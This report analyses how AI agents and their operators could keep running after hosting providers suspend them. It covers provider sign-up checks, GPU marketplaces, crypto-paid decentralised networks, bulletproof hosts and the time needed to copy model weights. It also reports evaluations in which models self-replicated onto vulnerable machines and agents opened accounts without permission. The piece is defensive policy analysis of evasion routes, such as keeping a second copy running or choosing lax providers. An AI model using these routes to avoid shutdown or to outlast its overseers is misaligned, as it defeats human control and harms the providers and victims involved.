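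### An operator moving an agent and an agent moving itself

An operator who already has a backup, a second account and a means of payment could restart the agent within minutes, and a script could automate most of the steps.

Resuming on another provider is harder for an agent if no person helps it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At the first level, an agent relies on a person for its accounts and money. At the second, it earns and spends its own money but still runs on one machine, so switching off that machine stops it however much money it has. At the third, it can rent new machines, copy its files and keys to them, and keep running there. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own code and tactics when providers change their defences.

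Qu and colleagues give a condition for surviving repeated suspensions:

rate at which new copies start > rate at which providers stop them

A copy has to start a replacement before its provider stops it. That gives it about three days if providers act as quickly as the average host in the 2018 malware figures, or an hour if they act that fast. This time limit is a less useful guide when one decision can stop many copies. For example, if copies on ten providers all used the same key for a hosted model and had no alternative, the model company could stall them all by cancelling the key.

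The agent also has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents can do this for long. They cite one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a 2025 test in which an agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Newer models may well do better. That $200 would pay for a $6-a-month server for almost three years, but the agent would also have to pay for its model.

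Some companies now let an agent open accounts in its user's name. Cloudflare (2026) launched a scheme for this with the payments company Stripe in April 2026. The user logs in to Stripe, which vouches for the user's identity, and Cloudflare then creates an account and gives the agent a token for using it. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms, but the agent can do the rest. By default, Stripe limits the agent's spending to $100 a month with each provider. Stripe quotes an executive of Fly.io, a hosting company in the scheme, who says people already run their agents on Fly.io.

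The scheme saves a suspended operator some work in opening the next account. But each account uses the same Stripe login, so Stripe could refuse a known abuser at every participating provider. That advantage may not last, because Cloudflare lets any platform with logged-in users take Stripe's role. An operator Stripe has banned could try a platform that has less information about its users.

### How entry checks differ among providers

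Four kinds of provider could host the agent next. The table describes common practice, and individual companies differ.

| Kind of provider | What a new customer faces | Usual payment | Who can halt the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | Email and phone verification, a payment card, and often a low limit on GPUs | Card, or invoice for large customers | The cloud company |
| Specialist GPU company | Anything from a card payment to a negotiated contract | Card, prepaid credit or invoice | The GPU company, or the data centre that houses its machines |
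| GPU marketplace | Sign-up with the marketplace, usually without any check by the hardware's owner | Prepaid credit, sometimes bought with cryptocurrency | The hardware's owner, and probably the marketplace |
| Decentralised compute network | Sometimes only a cryptocurrency wallet | Cryptocurrency | The hardware's owner |

Large clouds require the most from small customers at sign-up, but their GPU limits may do more than these checks to slow an operator who needs a powerful server immediately.

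Specialist GPU companies range from firms that lease thousands of chips under long contracts to websites that rent out single chips by the hour. The leasing firms get to know their customers before taking their money. The hourly rental sites compete on convenience and have less reason to question customers, but their contracts can still give them broad powers. GPUhub's *Custom Instance Agreement*, for example, lets the company cut a customer's internet access or end the contract if the customer's violations lead to complaints from outsiders.

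Marketplaces sell computing more like a commodity. A listing on SF Compute gives the price, start time, duration, region, and number and type of machines. This makes it easy to switch suppliers when a machine fails, and equally easy after a suspension.

A decentralised compute network replaces the marketplace company with shared software, usually a blockchain, which matches jobs with machines and passes on payments. Customers pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. As Qu and colleagues explain, whoever holds a wallet's cryptographic keys controls the money in it, without needing a verified identity. This suits an agent with no bank account. Providers also have no central customer account to close, although a website that sells access to the network can set its own conditions.

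Cheap computing is therefore available with weak checks, but strict providers still matter. An operator who moves to an obscure marketplace may get slower or less reliable machines, and other companies may be more suspicious of traffic from that marketplace's addresses.

### Stopping a job when the marketplace does not own the hardware

If an agent attacks a company from a machine rented through a GPU marketplace, the victim can look up the network address and will probably find the name of a data centre or internet carrier. The marketplace may not appear in the records. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* describes renting a machine through the marketplace Vast.ai and receiving one in Czechia from an unnamed supplier. A lookup of the machine's address suggested two possible companies.

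The data centre can disconnect the machine or pass the complaint to the hardware's owner, who can end the job or turn off the power. However, some marketplaces require owners to honour each rental until its end date, so an owner may want the marketplace's approval before ending one early. A complaint could therefore pass between these companies for hours, even though each of them could act on it.

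The marketplace can close the renter's account. It can probably also end the job remotely, since it usually controls rentals through software on the owner's machine. If the account stays open, the operator can rent from another owner on the same marketplace within minutes, without a new sign-up or payment method.

On a decentralised network, the hardware's owner and the data centre have the same powers as they do elsewhere, but there may be nobody who can close an account across the whole network. If one owner halts the agent, its operator can offer the job again and wait for another owner to accept it. Owners could agree to refuse jobs from a particular wallet, but opening a new wallet is free.

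### What has to move

An agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere is easy to move. Its loop is public software, and its memory and settings may take up a few megabytes. The operator mainly needs a recent backup, since a suspension may lock the original disk.

An agent with its own open-weight model has much more to copy. The copying time is:

seconds = gigabytes × 8 ÷ connection speed in gigabits per second

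A 600-gigabyte model would nearly fill the memory of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. Downloading it from a public site takes 80 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, or eight minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

Finding the new machine may take longer, because the operator needs a server with eight large GPUs. A large cloud may refuse a new customer's request for one until staff raise the account's limit, and other companies may have none available that day.

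Cost is a bigger obstacle for an agent that has to support itself. If each GPU costs $2 an hour (an assumed price), eight cost $384 a day, while the $6 server costs about 20 cents a day. The agent that earned $200 in a week could rent the eight GPUs for about twelve and a half hours with that money. An operator could save money by choosing a smaller model, but the agent would be less capable.

A suspension by a GPU company should therefore delay an agent more than a suspension by a company that rents out small servers. For an agent on a small server, opening the next account may be the slowest part of the move.

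### Tests of whether AI models can obtain computing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself. Its tasks cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, starting a copy there and keeping it running. They include a simulated AWS sign-up and a simple identity check.

In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at starting copies on new machines and keeping access to them.

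AISI tested models on simplified tasks and judged that they were unlikely to succeed in copying themselves in real conditions. An agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If there were four steps and it had a 60% chance at each (a simplification), it would complete all four only 13% of the time, though it might be able to try again. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not mean a model would try to copy itself unprompted.

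These results are more than a year old, and later events make them look less reassuring. In July 2026, agents in AISI's cyber tests opened accounts at real companies' online services without permission, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agents were running with some safety filters off, and opening an account is only one step towards renting and keeping a server.

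An agent might also take over a machine instead of renting one, which would make sign-up checks irrelevant. In an experiment published in May 2026, researchers had models break into other computers and set up copies there. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that the computers were deliberately vulnerable and that real networks often have stronger protection. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Security experts told Live Science that scale was the biggest practical obstacle. It mainly affects agents that have to copy a large model to the new machine.

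### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosts, known as "bulletproof" hosts, sell protection from suspension. In November 2025, nine government agencies from six countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, issued guidance on them called *Bulletproof Defense*. According to the guidance, these hosts don't respond in good faith to victims or courts. They increasingly resell machines from legitimate clouds and data centres, which may not know who the final customers are. The cloud or data centre can then still switch the machine off, even if the bulletproof host refuses.

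*Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) draws on rare internal records from one of these companies. Dutch investigators copied the company's records in a 2020 raid and gave the researchers access to nine years of abuse reports. The company had received more than 1.3 million reports and sent its clients about 9,000 notifications, roughly one for every 140 reports. One notification could cover several reports, so the company didn't necessarily ignore the rest. But notifying a client is a much weaker step than stopping a server.

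The host's response depended on the type of abuse and on who complained. It often passed on reports of child sexual abuse material and spam but largely neglected reports of port scanning. It ignored many individual complainants, while police inquiries and threats to block its traffic had more effect. A company that complained to this host about an agent probing its servers would probably have achieved nothing.

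Reputable hosts may also be slow to act on complaints about scanning. Bijmans and colleagues reproduce an industry group's 2015 recommendations, which give port scanning "very low" priority, password guessing "medium", and servers that control infected machines "high". A victim who complains while an agent is still scanning could therefore wait longer than one who complains after a break-in.

### Whether abuse returns after a host closes

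The Dutch company was still in business in 2025, five years after the raid. Other cases suggest that abuse often continues after action against a host, though *Marked for Disruption* (2021) notes that few studies track how malware operations respond to a takedown.

The well-known bulletproof host yalishanda ran into trouble in April 2026. Its owner was under house arrest in Russia, and customers complained that the service was down. *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by the security company Intel 471, tracked 2,240 website domains belonging to yalishanda's customers. In June, 1,439 of them (64%) were still active.

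Most of the survivors, 1,156 of them, hadn't needed to move and still used machines that Intel 471 linked to yalishanda. The authorities had acted against the owner but left much of the equipment running. Of the other 283, 84 had moved to Cloudflare, and some had gone to Amazon and DigitalOcean. A former yalishanda reseller also appeared to have started a replacement service for $80 a domain.

It is hard to say how much abuse the disruption prevented, because criminals abandon domains all the time and Intel 471 gives no normal rate for comparison. The moves to Cloudflare, Amazon and DigitalOcean are still some progress, because these companies answer complaints, which makes the customers who moved easier to stop. CISA wants to push criminals towards such companies.

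Closing a service outright can help for a while. *Assessing the Aftermath*, by Vu, Collier and colleagues, studies a worldwide police operation against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. Attacks fell for about six weeks at most, which spared some people, but the trade continued.

These cases concern websites and services with many customers. A harmful agent with a single operator could move faster because it would have no customers to regain. Outsiders also might not notice the move, since no customers would complain when the agent disappeared.

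### Sharing information about suspended customers

A provider that suspends an operator could warn other providers. Spamhaus already publishes free lists of addresses and networks that send spam or malware, which companies use to block traffic. But these lists identify machines and networks, and an agent that moves to another provider gets a new address.

A new provider could recognise the operator only from something the operator used again, such as the payment card, the identity document or the key to a hosted model. Large clouds do not appear to routinely share such details about suspended customers. The consortium in the 2024 US proposal would have helped providers share signs of abuse, but the proposal has not become law.

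Shared notices would also spread mistakes. When Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway in May 2026, Railway still had machines at AWS. If Google had sent AWS a notice and AWS had acted on it automatically, Railway would have lost access to both providers, and an appeal to Google would not have restored its AWS account. A notice should therefore prompt the second provider to check its own evidence. The notice could also expire after a few days unless the first provider confirmed the abuse.

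Sharing is easier when the evidence is clear without further explanation. A victim can send the same complaint, with times and addresses, to every provider it finds in its logs. No provider has to reveal a customer's identity, but the complaint reaches only the providers whose machines the agent has already used.

### Common identity checks

No worldwide rule requires every provider to ask for the same proof of identity, so a suspended operator can choose the provider that asks for the least. The 2024 US proposal would have covered American providers and their foreign resellers, but not independent foreign hosts or decentralised networks.

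CISA recommends that internet carriers check business customers' identities, bank details and company registrations. It also suggests requiring new customers to send a code from their email address or phone, because bulletproof hosts often use addresses and numbers that can only receive messages. These checks are aimed at companies that want to resell infrastructure. They could expose a bulletproof host posing as an ordinary business, but they wouldn't catch a person who opens one small account.

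Stripe's scheme is closer to a common check for small customers, though it is voluntary and exists to make sign-up easier. If enough providers joined, losing a Stripe login could become a nuisance for an abusive operator, but the operator could still turn to any provider outside the scheme.

### Pressure from network carriers

A host that ignores complaints still needs other companies to carry its traffic. Some carriers now refuse to exchange traffic with such hosts, a step called de-peering, and some networks block their addresses. Bijmans and colleagues found that such threats to its business affected how the Dutch company treated its clients.

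CISA wants carriers to go further by agreeing on a code of conduct and writing it into their contracts with each other. They could block a host's malicious addresses for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and then ask the host to confirm that the abusive customers had gone. If the host did nothing, they would block it again. Carriers have no general duty to follow these recommendations.

A determined host can get around a block on its network number, the identifier that carriers use for each network. According to CISA, the host can get a new number in two to five business days and move its addresses to it. Blocking can also hurt innocent customers on the same network. It makes sense against a host that has ignored many complaints, but it is a poor way to stop one agent on DigitalOcean, because DigitalOcean can switch that agent off.

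### What delay achieves when the agent comes back

Even if an operator always finds another machine, the agent does nothing during the move. The share of time it spends running is:

running share = time to halt ÷ (time to halt + time to move)

The table uses the average response time of about 74.5 hours from the 2018 malware figures and an invented response time of one hour. It assumes that the agent runs on one machine at a time and that providers stop it equally fast each time.

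| Time to move | Running share if each halt takes 74.5 hours | Running share if each halt takes 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Over 99% | 98% |
| 1 day | 76% | 4% |
| 1 week | 31% | 0.6% |

If a script can move the agent in a minute, faster suspensions barely reduce the time it runs, though they force the operator to keep finding new accounts. If moving takes a day, suspending the agent after one hour instead of three days reduces its running time by about 95%. Entry checks and fast suspensions therefore work better together, and a check that only delays the next sign-up by a day can be worth having even if every operator eventually passes it.

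A victim can also use the delay to change stolen passwords, close the flaw that let the agent in and look for anything it left behind. The agent may then have to start the break-in again when it returns. Hugging Face closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials after locking out OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

A careful operator can avoid the delay by keeping a second copy running with another company. Only a provider or model company that can link the two copies has a good chance of stopping both at once.
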